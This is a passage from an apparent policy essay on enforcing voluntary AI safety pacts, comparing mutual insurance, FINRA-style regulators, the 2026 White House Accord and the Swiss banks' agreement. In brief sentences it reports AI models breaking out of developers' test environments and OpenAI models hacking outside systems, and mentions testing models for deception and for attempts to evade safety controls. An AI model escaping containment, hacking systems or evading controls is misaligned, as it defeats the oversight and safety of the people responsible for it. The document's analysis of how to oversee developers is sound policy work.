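A mutual could also fill a gap in the market. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject. But as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reported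 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Pooled liability would give members a reason to police one another. Suppose one of five developers could save $50 million a year by skipping a safety test, but skipping it would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. That would add $100 million a year to the expected damage.

1. **Without a pool**, the careless developer bears the whole $100 million, provided that it could pay for the accident. The other four lose nothing directly and have little financial reason to look into its testing.
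2. **With an equal pool**, each company would pay $2 billion after an accident. The skipped test now costs each of the other four $20 million a year in expected losses, or $80 million between them.
3. **The four want inspections.** If checking the developer's tests costs $30 million a year, none of them would pay for it alone to save $20 million. It is worth paying for together, so they have the mutual's staff do it.
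4. **The mutual charges for the risk.** When the inspectors find the missing test, the mutual raises the careless developer's premium by $80 million. The developer again faces the full $100 million and runs the test.

Pooling without inspection would make matters worse. The careless developer would save $50 million by skipping a test and bear only $20 million of the expected damage, so it would skip the test even though it would have run it without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. The pool gives members a motive to watch one another, but safety improves only if the mutual can also inspect them and change what they pay.

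A related proposal, published by Lawfare, reduces this problem by making frontier AI companies jointly liable only for catastrophic damage that the company at fault cannot pay for. That company could therefore lose everything before its rivals paid anything. This would be a liability regime rather than a voluntary pact. US nuclear operators already share the cost of one another's major accidents, and according to Reddy, this is partly why they set up their own safety institute.

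A mutual could also collect premiums in advance and make testing a condition of cover, so, unlike a sanctions body that can only issue fines, it would not have to pursue an offender for money after every breach. But members need liability insurance only to the extent that courts would make them pay for accidents. If the law rarely held developers liable, the pool would have little to pay out, and the members would have little reason to inspect one another.

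### Few members in a fast race

The main doubt is that frontier AI developers are not much like a trading community. Diamond dealers trade with one another, so a dealer loses his living when the others refuse to deal with him. An AI developer earns its money mostly from outside customers, who could keep buying from it after an expulsion. The diamond club could also replace any of its 2,000 members from a waiting list, while SAFA would lose one of only three founders.

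The diamond trade's institutions may not work in other industries for another reason. Richman (2006) argues that the trade's close community and family firms arose to meet its particular hazards. Diamonds are valuable, portable and easy to hide, so selling them on credit is especially risky. Bernstein likewise thought that a close community might be necessary to start such a system, though not to sustain it.

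The race between developers also threatens repeated dealing. Suppose that keeping to a pact costs a developer $100 million and its rivals' restraint is worth $120 million to it. By Sugden's condition, keeping to the pact is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is above 83%. A developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead might put the chance much lower. Diamond dealers faced a smaller version of this temptation with very valuable stones, because cheating once could gain them more than a good name was worth. Partly for this reason, they usually sold the largest stones at public auction. Developers have no obvious way to remove the temptation of a permanent lead.

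Supporters reply that shared liability would itself slow the race. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if each firm's finances depended on its peers, the firms would have reason to monitor one another and cooperate. It cites the largest US law firms, many of which set up mutual insurers. This shows that fierce competitors will share one another's losses, but a developer might take the lead by skipping a test, while a law firm seldom gains much by being careless.

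Having few members also helps a pool police itself. In the example above, each of the other four developers stood to lose $20 million a year from the skipped test. If 2,000 members shared the same risk equally, each would stand to lose only $50,000 a year and would hardly notice. Five companies are also easier to inspect than 2,000.

The leading developers may value their rivals' restraint at more than the $120 million in the example. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported him, The Straits Times reported. If restraint by the others were worth $400 million to each company, the pact would need only a one-in-four chance of continuing. But each company would still prefer to carry on while its rivals slowed down, so it would comply only if it believed that cheating would end their restraint.

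A private agreement can bind a frontier AI developer only if the other members are willing to punish one of the largest among them. A mutual insurer could refuse to cover the offender, but an uninsured developer could still sell its models unless its big customers and lenders insisted on insurance. Those customers and lenders would have to treat the developer as merchants and banks treated the cotton mills that ignored arbitration awards.

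## The view that private enforcement needs public authority behind it

A pact's members can punish one of their own only while it remains a member. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and would lose only $70 million by resigning first, so no fine could stop it. Supporters of this view conclude that a government must make companies join, keep those that leave out of the market, and be ready to take over if the private body is too lenient.

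Compulsory membership makes resigning more expensive. Suppose the law lets only members sell frontier models in the United States, where this developer earns $2 billion a year. Resigning would then cost it $2 billion a year instead of $70 million, so it would stay in the pact, where the sanctions body can fine it.

The threat of a government takeover puts pressure on the private body itself. Its members pay for it and may urge it to be lenient. But if leniency would lead the government to impose rules they like even less, they have a reason to let the body punish the worst offenders. BBB National Programs runs private schemes, yet its *Industry Self-Regulation* lists the threat of referring offenders to the government as an effective mechanism.

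### A rising scale of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how to combine private and public enforcement. They advised regulators to begin with persuasion and to escalate only if a company keeps offending, first to warning letters, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of its licence and finally revocation. They drew this scale as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

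A company takes a polite warning more seriously if it knows that the regulator can eventually close it down. Warnings from a private body that cannot take away a company's right to do business carry less weight.

Nobody expects a regulator that can only close companies down to do so over a single offence. Suppose the developer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught skipping the test, and that being caught would bring a $300 million fine and $50 million in lost reputation. If it also expected to lose its US sales for a year, worth $2 billion, the expected cost of skipping would be $235 million, and it would run the test. But if it thinks the regulator would expel only one offender in twenty, the threat of expulsion adds just $100 million to the expected cost of being caught. The expected cost of skipping falls to $45 million, and the developer skips the test. A six-month suspension works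 better if the regulator is sure to impose it. It would cost the developer $1 billion, bringing the expected cost of skipping to $135 million, which is more than the gain.

Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government can first let an industry regulate itself and threaten to impose stricter arrangements if the companies abuse this freedom. One such arrangement is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the government approves them or sends them back. The company's own compliance staff look for breaches and must tell the government if managers ignore what they find. The government can then punish the company for breaking the rules the company wrote.

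For AI, this would mean that developers keep their safety frameworks but need permission to rewrite them. Anthropic would have needed permission in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that approving a separate rulebook for every company would be costly, but this matters less with only a handful of frontier developers. They also saw that companies might write rules that help them evade the spirit of the law. That danger is greater in AI, where companies often understand their models better than the government does.

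### How FINRA enforces its rules

Most proposals for AI instead copy FINRA, which enforces a common rulebook on all US brokerage firms. Its legal basis goes back to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to a Cato Institute article. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). FINRA was created in 2007, when NASD combined with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members (Gruver, 2026, *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*).

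The Maloney Act let the association require its members to treat outsiders like ordinary customers, so a dealer who stayed out could not buy securities from members at the trade discount. This gave dealers a strong reason to join because they constantly traded with one another. Membership was still voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public. AI developers earn most of their money from customers outside the industry, so a similar incentive would probably be much weaker for them.

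FINRA writes rules for its member firms, examines them, and enforces its own rules and federal securities law. When its staff find a violation, the firm can settle or contest the charge before a hearing panel. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. It also registers the people who work for brokers, so it can bar an individual from the industry, a power that the main proposals for AI lack.

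In June 2021, FINRA fined the brokerage app Robinhood $57 million for failures that included misleading customers, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The fine was FINRA's largest up to then and equaled roughly 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. Robinhood could not avoid such penalties by resigning, because it needed FINRA membership to do business with the public. The Cato Institute notes that expulsion from FINRA may amount to exclusion from the securities industry.

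FINRA's history also includes direct government intervention, not just the threat of it. In 1975, after the private bodies had left gaps in regulation, Congress gave the SEC more authority to review their rules and disciplinary decisions, change their rules and enforce federal law directly. FINRA is therefore evidence for private enforcement under close supervision, but it provides little evidence of what a distant threat of takeover could achieve.

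The Cato Institute argues that close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. A federal appeals court has found, at an early stage of a case, that FINRA probably cannot use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviews the decision.

### Who controls FINRA

The main criticism of FINRA is that it is too close to the firms it regulates. In 1996, the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that Nasdaq's market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares there, had undue influence over its regulation. The SEC imposed 14 requirements on NASD, including giving people from outside the industry a large role in governing it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

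In this episode, NASD failed to enforce some of its rules even though it had statutory backing and SEC oversight. This suggests that public backing is not enough, but the episode also supports the weaker claim that public backing is necessary, because the SEC could investigate NASD and make it change.

FINRA now wants to loosen that remedy. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 10 board seats for the industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for public members. The board has 22 to 25 seats in all, so 11 to 14 are for the public. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. The proposal would also let the industry hold majorities on the finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees.

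FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient and add expertise. It also says that circumstances have changed since 1996, because NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which ended the conflicts of interest that came from running a market. Professional staff decide on enforcement, disputed cases go through a separate process, and the SEC still supervises the whole system. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

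The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest but not the broader one, since brokerage firms still gain from lenient rules and pay for the body that writes them. The staff's independence is a better answer, but a board with an industry majority could influence the staff through budgets and appointments without interfering in individual cases. FINRA must at least ask the SEC before making the change, whereas the members of a purely private pact could make it by a vote.

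A private AI body could copy one of FINRA's safeguards without any law. FINRA keeps the money from fines separate from its operating budget and restricts how it spends that money, according to FINRA (2026). Staff salaries therefore do not depend on fines. If they did, staff would have a reason to punish too much.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier Examiner article that called bodies like FINRA opaque and unaccountable because they exercise powers that belong to government. Anyone who wants a stronger private body for AI has to answer both sets of critics.

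### The plans for an AI body on the same model

The idea of a FINRA for AI developed quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dates his proposal to April. Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the most prominent version in July.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would set benchmarks and count any model scoring above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whether its developer was American or foreign. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety controls. It would update the tests often, perhaps every three months at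 first, and eventually write some that developers could not see in advance, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Under the plan, developers would at first voluntarily share each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved effective, no one could deploy a model in the United States unless it had passed.

The first stage is barely stronger than the voluntary promises made since 2023. Hassabis named no penalty for a developer that declined to share a model or released it despite a bad result. The second stage would have FINRA's force, because failing the test would keep a product out of the world's richest market. The plan therefore depends on reaching the second stage. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the testing was good enough for that, so developers that disliked the reviews could argue for years that it was not.

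Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to skip the voluntary stage and create a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would close the gap in Hassabis's plan, but Congress or the administration would have to act first, whereas voluntary reviews could start as soon as the companies agreed. Hassabis hoped to have his watchdog running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

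Neither the voluntary nor the compulsory review would cover what a developer does with a model before planning to release it. In some recent incidents, models broke out of their developers' test environments, so a rule about releases would have applied too late to prevent them.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Under the plan, an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan appealed partly because it promised predictability. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The plan would give AI companies, and Wall Street firms worried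 about cyberattacks, a larger role in setting standards. In July, it was still unclear who would fund the regulator, how it would assess models and what the SEC would do.

### Five design problems

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought a body modeled on FINRA could work but saw five open questions about its design.

They first warned that a body funded by the AI companies it judges may lose its independence and come to resemble the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. That arrangement undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public majority was meant to deal with this problem, but they noted worries that public members can develop conflicts of interest of their own. They proposed dividing the work instead. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards,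 the companies would fund shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations.

The second problem is access to models and a shortage of people who can test them. Companies now decide release by release whether evaluators may see a model. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to models, including those used only inside the company, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This is a good idea for a private pact too, since it needs only a contract. Nguyen and colleagues also propose secure careers for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators would not treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer.

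Measurement is harder to solve by agreement. Models soon reach the top of many benchmarks, and a certificate for one version may not hold after the developer changes it. Nguyen and colleagues recommended certifying a company's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single result. This would also help a board defend its penalties. Keeping a model off the market can cost its developer billions of dollars, and the developer will appeal if the test result is uncertain. It is easier to prove that a company skipped a required test than that its model is too dangerous to sell.

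The body would also discover secrets that foreign spies would want. An AI evaluator may learn, for example, how a model could help someone attack a power grid, whereas a FINRA examiner has never found anything that was itself a national security asset. The proposed answer is to publish a general rating, give the company the confidential findings and classify the dangerous details. The public rating is important for enforcement because a company loses little reputation over a finding that nobody outside the government can read.

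Lastly, foreign governments may not accept the judgements of an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust it either if it studies cyberattacks but ignores jobs and privacy. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on the body for allied governments and public interest groups. More seats could slow decisions, but a body that other governments trusted might be able to keep an unsafe model out of their markets too.

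### One part of regulation

Even a well-designed body of this kind would leave much of AI governance to others. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) that such organisations can have a narrow role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The public concerns he lists include the use of AI in weapons and military decisions. A body that reviews commercial models before release would have little say over how an army uses them later.

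FINRA's situation supports his view. It regulates brokerage firms, while the SEC enforces securities law directly and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for fraud. If FINRA misses a violation, one of them may still catch it, but an AI body with no other regulators around it would have no such backup.

Gruver is more hopeful about what a private body can achieve. He argues that no consumer or business would use AI not covered by its standards, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But the comparison leaves out that the law requires nearly all brokers who serve the public to join FINRA. Without that requirement, some investors would probably choose a cheaper broker that had not joined, and businesses might do the same with AI.

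The Cato Institute would let private organisations write standards, test models and audit companies. A federal agency would decide whether to impose penalties, suspend a release or exclude a developer from the market, or would at least review such decisions promptly before they took effect. The institute also prefers several specialised bodies, each under an agency that knows the field, to a single body for all of AI. Developers might then look for the most lenient evaluator.

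### Why the federal plan stalled

All of these designs depend on a government willing to act, and in 2026 the US government was divided. In May, President Trump's adviser David Sacks and some technology executives objected to a planned order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump postponed the signing a few hours before it was due, mainly because he disliked regulation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Under the version he issued in June, developers could choose whether to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

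Tech Policy Press reported that Sacks had worried voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory, even after officials rewrote the May draft to rule out mandatory licences. Hassabis's plan openly included a move to compulsory reviews. That move would give his proposed body real power, but it was therefore also the part of the plan most likely to turn opponents of regulation against it.

The administration later circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The plan stalled amid opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia and weak support within the administration. Even a signed order might not have been enough. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities law, so making membership compulsory for AI developers would probably take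 an act of Congress.

SAFA has no such law behind it. If this view is right, its founders will follow its rules only as long as doing so requires little sacrifice, unless Congress or a later administration makes membership a condition of selling frontier models.

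## The view that industry pacts mainly protect their members

Some critics argue that a weak pact can be worse than none because it can prevent a stricter law, burden the members' smaller rivals, and make a careless company look responsible. Each charge needs its own evidence, since a pact that prevents a stricter law may not harm competitors.

### Forestalling a stricter law

People who want a new law have to organise, hire experts and persuade legislators, while the industry lobbies against them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can take advantage of this. In the model, the companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether organising is worth the expense. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. If they don't, they get only the voluntary restraint.

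The companies treat consumers better, but only enough to make a political campaign not worth mounting. This keeps consumers out of politics, much as a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less profitable.

For example, a hypothetical law on safety testing would be worth $100 million to the public and cost developers $80 million. A campaign for it would cost the public $30 million and would certainly succeed.

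1. **With no pact**, the public campaigns and ends up $70 million better off. The developers pay $80 million.
2. **With a pact worth $50 million to the public**, the law would still add another $50 million. That is more than the campaign costs, so the public campaigns anyway.
3. **With a pact worth $71 million**, the law would add only $29 million, and the public stays at home. If this pact costs the developers $45 million, they save $35 million by adopting it.

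The public gets less safety than the law would have provided, but it is $1 million better off because it has not paid for a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides in this way, counting the cost of influencing policy. The public can always campaign instead, so it accepts a pact only if that leaves it at least as well off as a campaign would.

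Real campaigns often fail, which lets companies offer less. Let L be the value of the law to the public, C the cost of the campaign and s its chance of success. If the pact would survive a failed campaign, the public stays at home when the pact is worth at least

**L − C / s**

If the public's campaign for a law has a one-in-two chance of success, a pact worth $40 million is enough to prevent it. If the chance is three in ten or lower, the developers need to offer nothing, because the public would not campaign even without a pact. Companies should therefore restrain themselves most when a law is a serious threat. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases as membership of conservation groups grew, and the economists took that growth as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

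Experiments also suggest that modest pacts reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so it might be weaker for the White House Accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, or for a standards body with three founders.

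The public loses if it overestimates the pact. In the example, people who believe the pact is worth $75 million will not campaign, even if it is worth only $10 million, and that mistake costs the public $60 million. The mistake is easy to make about AI safety because outsiders seldom see how developers test their models. The public can also lose if the companies weaken the pact after the campaign ends. A developer can rewrite a voluntary rule in a day, while a new campaign may take years. The model's reassuring result also covers only people who could have campaigned. An accident with an American AI system might hurt people in countries with no influence over Congress, and the developers do not need to offer them anything.

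### Raising rivals' costs

A company may welcome an expensive rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is a particular danger with safety tests, because a test costs a small developer about as much as a large one.

If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them. A company with $100 million in revenue spends 20%, which may be more than its entire profit. If the small company leaves the market and its customers bring the large one an extra $50 million in profit a year, the large company gains $30 million a year after paying for its own testing and audits.

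Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more exposed. Other companies can run their models without paying them, so they often have less revenue to cover the tests. They could not follow some rules at any price. For example, a pact might require developers to watch for misuse and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do both, but one that has published the weights cannot get the copies back.

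A private pact does not bind companies that have not signed it. It can raise their costs only if someone else insists on compliance, such as a bank that buys only certified models or an insurer that covers only members. Compulsory membership would have the greatest effect. Some people want a government to stop members from leaving, but the same law would also give members more power over their rivals.

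A pact can also be lenient on its founders while burdening smaller competitors. The founders might require audits that they already pay for but set no limit on how fast they release new models. Small competitors would then face a new expense, and the public would be little safer.

However, a heavy burden on small developers does not prove that the founders want to exclude them. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's if it has the same abilities. Nobody can recall open weights after release, which is a good reason to test them carefully beforehand. A rule looks more suspicious if it also covers models that pose no unusual danger.

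Rules can spare most small companies by applying only above a threshold. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from two House members that would require only the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. SAFA's benchmarks could also spare most small companies, but its founders would have a say in where to set them, while their smaller rivals might not. Competition law may limit how far the founders could use that power against outsiders.

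### Credibility without change

Joining a pact can improve a company's reputation even if its conduct stays the same. A developer that spends nothing on safety might pay $1 million to join and win $20 million in business from customers who want a responsible supplier. Without inspections, it would make $19 million from joining, the same as a developer that spends $50 million on safety. Critics have accused the chemical industry's safety programme of protecting the reputations of poor performers in this way.

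Careful members also lose once customers realise that membership means little, so they have their own reason to want inspections. But customers may take years to realise this, and politicians may credit the pact before then.

On the day of the White House Accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation and committed to no legislation. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he instead praised the industry's statement of principles and its "robust internal controls". When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Neither man could yet point to any controls that the accord had produced. The same day, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the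 company's models began hacking outside systems.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was one of two well-known critics who had spoken out the week before. He wanted Congress to pass a law. In Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026), he said that politicians and law enforcement had to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, "and that has to be a required thing". He also said, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." This was an exaggeration, because Trump and some of his advisers were content with it. But several heads of AI companies had also called for more than their own promises.

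Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs at Meta until early 2025, was asked at a conference in Amsterdam about Mark Zuckerberg's reported resistance to a standards body modelled on FINRA. He had not followed Zuckerberg's comments, but he said that companies could not carry on marking their "own homework for the next 10, 20 years" (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He expected the public backlash against AI, which he saw in cancelled data centre projects, to get worse without basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody.

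Clegg wanted a law, but he thought that the standards need not include testing before release. He called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers had added rules for generative AI to a bill designed before ChatGPT. He objected to companies judging themselves, so a pact with an independent sanctions body might partly meet his objection. Gates's objection would remain, because companies could still decline to join.

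### The Senate bill on the day of the accord

While the executives were visiting the White House on 29 September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had sought unanimous consent for the bill, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Any single senator can stop a bill under this procedure, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*, so the Senate never voted on it.

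Roll Call reported that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

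Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. The same question applies to a pact, because public shareholders may gain from an early release long before anyone knows whether it was safe.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI development as a race with China. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

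The evidence does not show that the accord killed Warner's bill. Cruz's reported reasons concerned the bill itself, and one objection was enough to block it. Talks on Cruz's own bill had also stalled before anyone signed the accord. Early that morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election.

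### Whether a law was a real alternative

Defenders of the accord can reply that it displaced no law because no federal law was close to passing. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance for Congress to act before the election as "essentially shut" by mid-September. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, and lists no later action.

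If the alternative was no rules at all, even a weak pact may be a small improvement. That would also weaken the claim that the companies needed the accord to avoid a law. In the numerical example, developers facing so little political risk would have had no reason to offer anything, so the companies probably had other motives, such as reassuring customers or pleasing the president.

But Congress was still considering AI legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources saw the bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026)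 reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. A serious accident could also change the odds of passing a law within days. The greater risk from the accord is therefore that it makes a later law less likely, and a bill's failure on the day of the signing doesn't show whether it does.

Even without a pact, developers would have faced some regulation, because California, New York and Illinois had already passed AI safety laws. The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws. If companies could use a voluntary pact to persuade Congress to override those laws without replacing them with a strong federal one, the public would have less protection than before, and the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

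The developers' behaviour does not fit the sceptical view neatly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight of their standards body. Stan notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council six days before the accord. A company may ask for regulation because it expects to influence the rules, but it would be unlikely to ask if its only aim were to avoid them.

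Some of the lawmakers behind state AI laws also want a pact. On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They asked for an independently verified agreement (Capitol Releases, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). Such an agreement would make it harder for a company to gain a reputation for safety without changing its conduct, and would help legislators judge whether they still needed a stricter law.

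## How the Swiss banks' agreement punished its members

Sceptics expect a private body to be lenient with the companies that fund it. Supporters of private agreements expect members to want offenders punished, because one company's scandal can damage the rest. The Swiss banks' agreement provides a test of both expectations, because it has been in force for almost 50 years and its judges publish reports on their decisions.

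### The Chiasso scandal

In April 1977, Credit Suisse disclosed heavy losses at its branch in Chiasso, a Swiss town on the Italian border. For years, managers there had taken deposits from Italian customers, many of whom were evading Italy's limits on moving money abroad. The managers passed more than a billion francs to Texon, a finance company in Liechtenstein, which invested it in Italian businesses that lost money. The branch had guaranteed the deposits, so Credit Suisse had to make up the loss.

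The scandal embarrassed every Swiss bank because it suggested that they took foreign money without asking whose it was. The Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, agreed a code of conduct with the Swiss Bankers Association, and the banks that signed it also became parties. The code came into force on 1 July 1977, less than three months after Credit Suisse's disclosure, whereas a new law would probably have taken years. The central bank withdrew in 1987, leaving a contract between the association and the banks. A public authority therefore helped to found the best-known example of private enforcement and was a party to it for the first ten years.

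Nearly every bank signed, because a bank that refused would have had to explain to the central bank why it would not check who its customers were. Signing also demanded little of an honest bank, and politicians were calling for stricter laws. Those calls continued after the agreement. The Social Democrats launched a popular initiative to curb bank secrecy, which voters rejected in 1984. Tobias Bauer, a critic of the banks, titled a chapter on the agreement "Kosmetik statt Taten" ("cosmetics instead of deeds").

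The Aufsichtskommission VSB, or Supervisory Board, judges breaches of the agreement. Its *Praxis der Aufsichtskommission zur Sorgfaltspflicht der Banken 2005–2010* reports that 360 banks had joined by the end of 2010. *Tätigkeitsbericht und Praxis der Aufsichtskommission zur Sorgfaltspflicht der Banken*, by the board's secretary, Eichenberger, lists 236 banks and 24 securities firms as members in June 2022. The number fell mainly because Switzerland had fewer banks. Members now have little to gain by leaving, because they would escape only the private fines. A state ordinance applies the rules on identifying customers and owners to non-members too.

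### What the banks promised

A bank must first identify its customer. When an individual comes to a branch, the bank inspects a passport or similar document and keeps a copy. For a company, it obtains a commercial register extract no more than twelve months old. The duty also covers safe-deposit boxes and numbered accounts, which carry a number or code word in place of the customer's name.

The bank must also establish who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person to whom the money really belongs. This is often the customer, but a lawyer may hold an account for a client, or a company with no staff or offices may hold one for a family. The customer signs a declaration called Form A, giving the owner's name, date of birth, nationality and address and promising to report any change.

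Form A warns that deliberately giving false information is a criminal offence. The private agreement thus relies partly on criminal law for its force, since a customer who lies to the bank risks prosecution. Eichenberger reports that the board rejected one bank's own version of a related form because it left out the warning.

Under the Swiss Bankers Association's 2008 text, a bank could assume that the customer owned the money until it noticed something unusual. The text's examples included a deposit far too large for what the bank knew of the customer's finances, and a power of attorney for someone with no evident close link to the customer. If a teacher earning 90,000 francs a year wanted to deposit 5 million, the bank would have to ask her who owned the money and obtain a signed Form A. If it still had serious doubts after further enquiries, it would have to turn her away, even with the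 signed form.

Doubts can also arise years later. The board treated it as unusual when a customer's private account handled currency deals totalling more than a billion francs. In such a case, the bank must repeat its checks and, if the doubts persist, end the relationship. But it may not end the relationship once the law requires it to report the customer to the authorities.

The 2016 version dropped the general assumption that the customer is the owner. *Case law from the second half of 2024* (Delaloye, 2025) describes a case in which the board had to remind a firm that this assumption no longer applied. The Swiss Bankers Association's 2020 text lets a bank skip the declaration for an individual only if the bank has no doubts and records this.

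The remaining duties are much narrower. A bank may not give "active assistance" in capital flight, which means moving money out of a country that forbids or restricts this. For instance, it may not arrange meetings abroad to collect the money or pay commissions to people who smuggle it. But it may accept a foreign customer's money once it is in Switzerland. An Italian who carried banknotes over the border to Chiasso could still open an account there if the bank identified him properly.

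The rule on tax evasion forbids banks from deceiving authorities with incomplete or misleading documents, such as a statement with a false date or a missing item. It does not require banks to ask whether a customer pays tax, and it lets them issue a statement for one account without mentioning the customer's others.

### How a case proceeds

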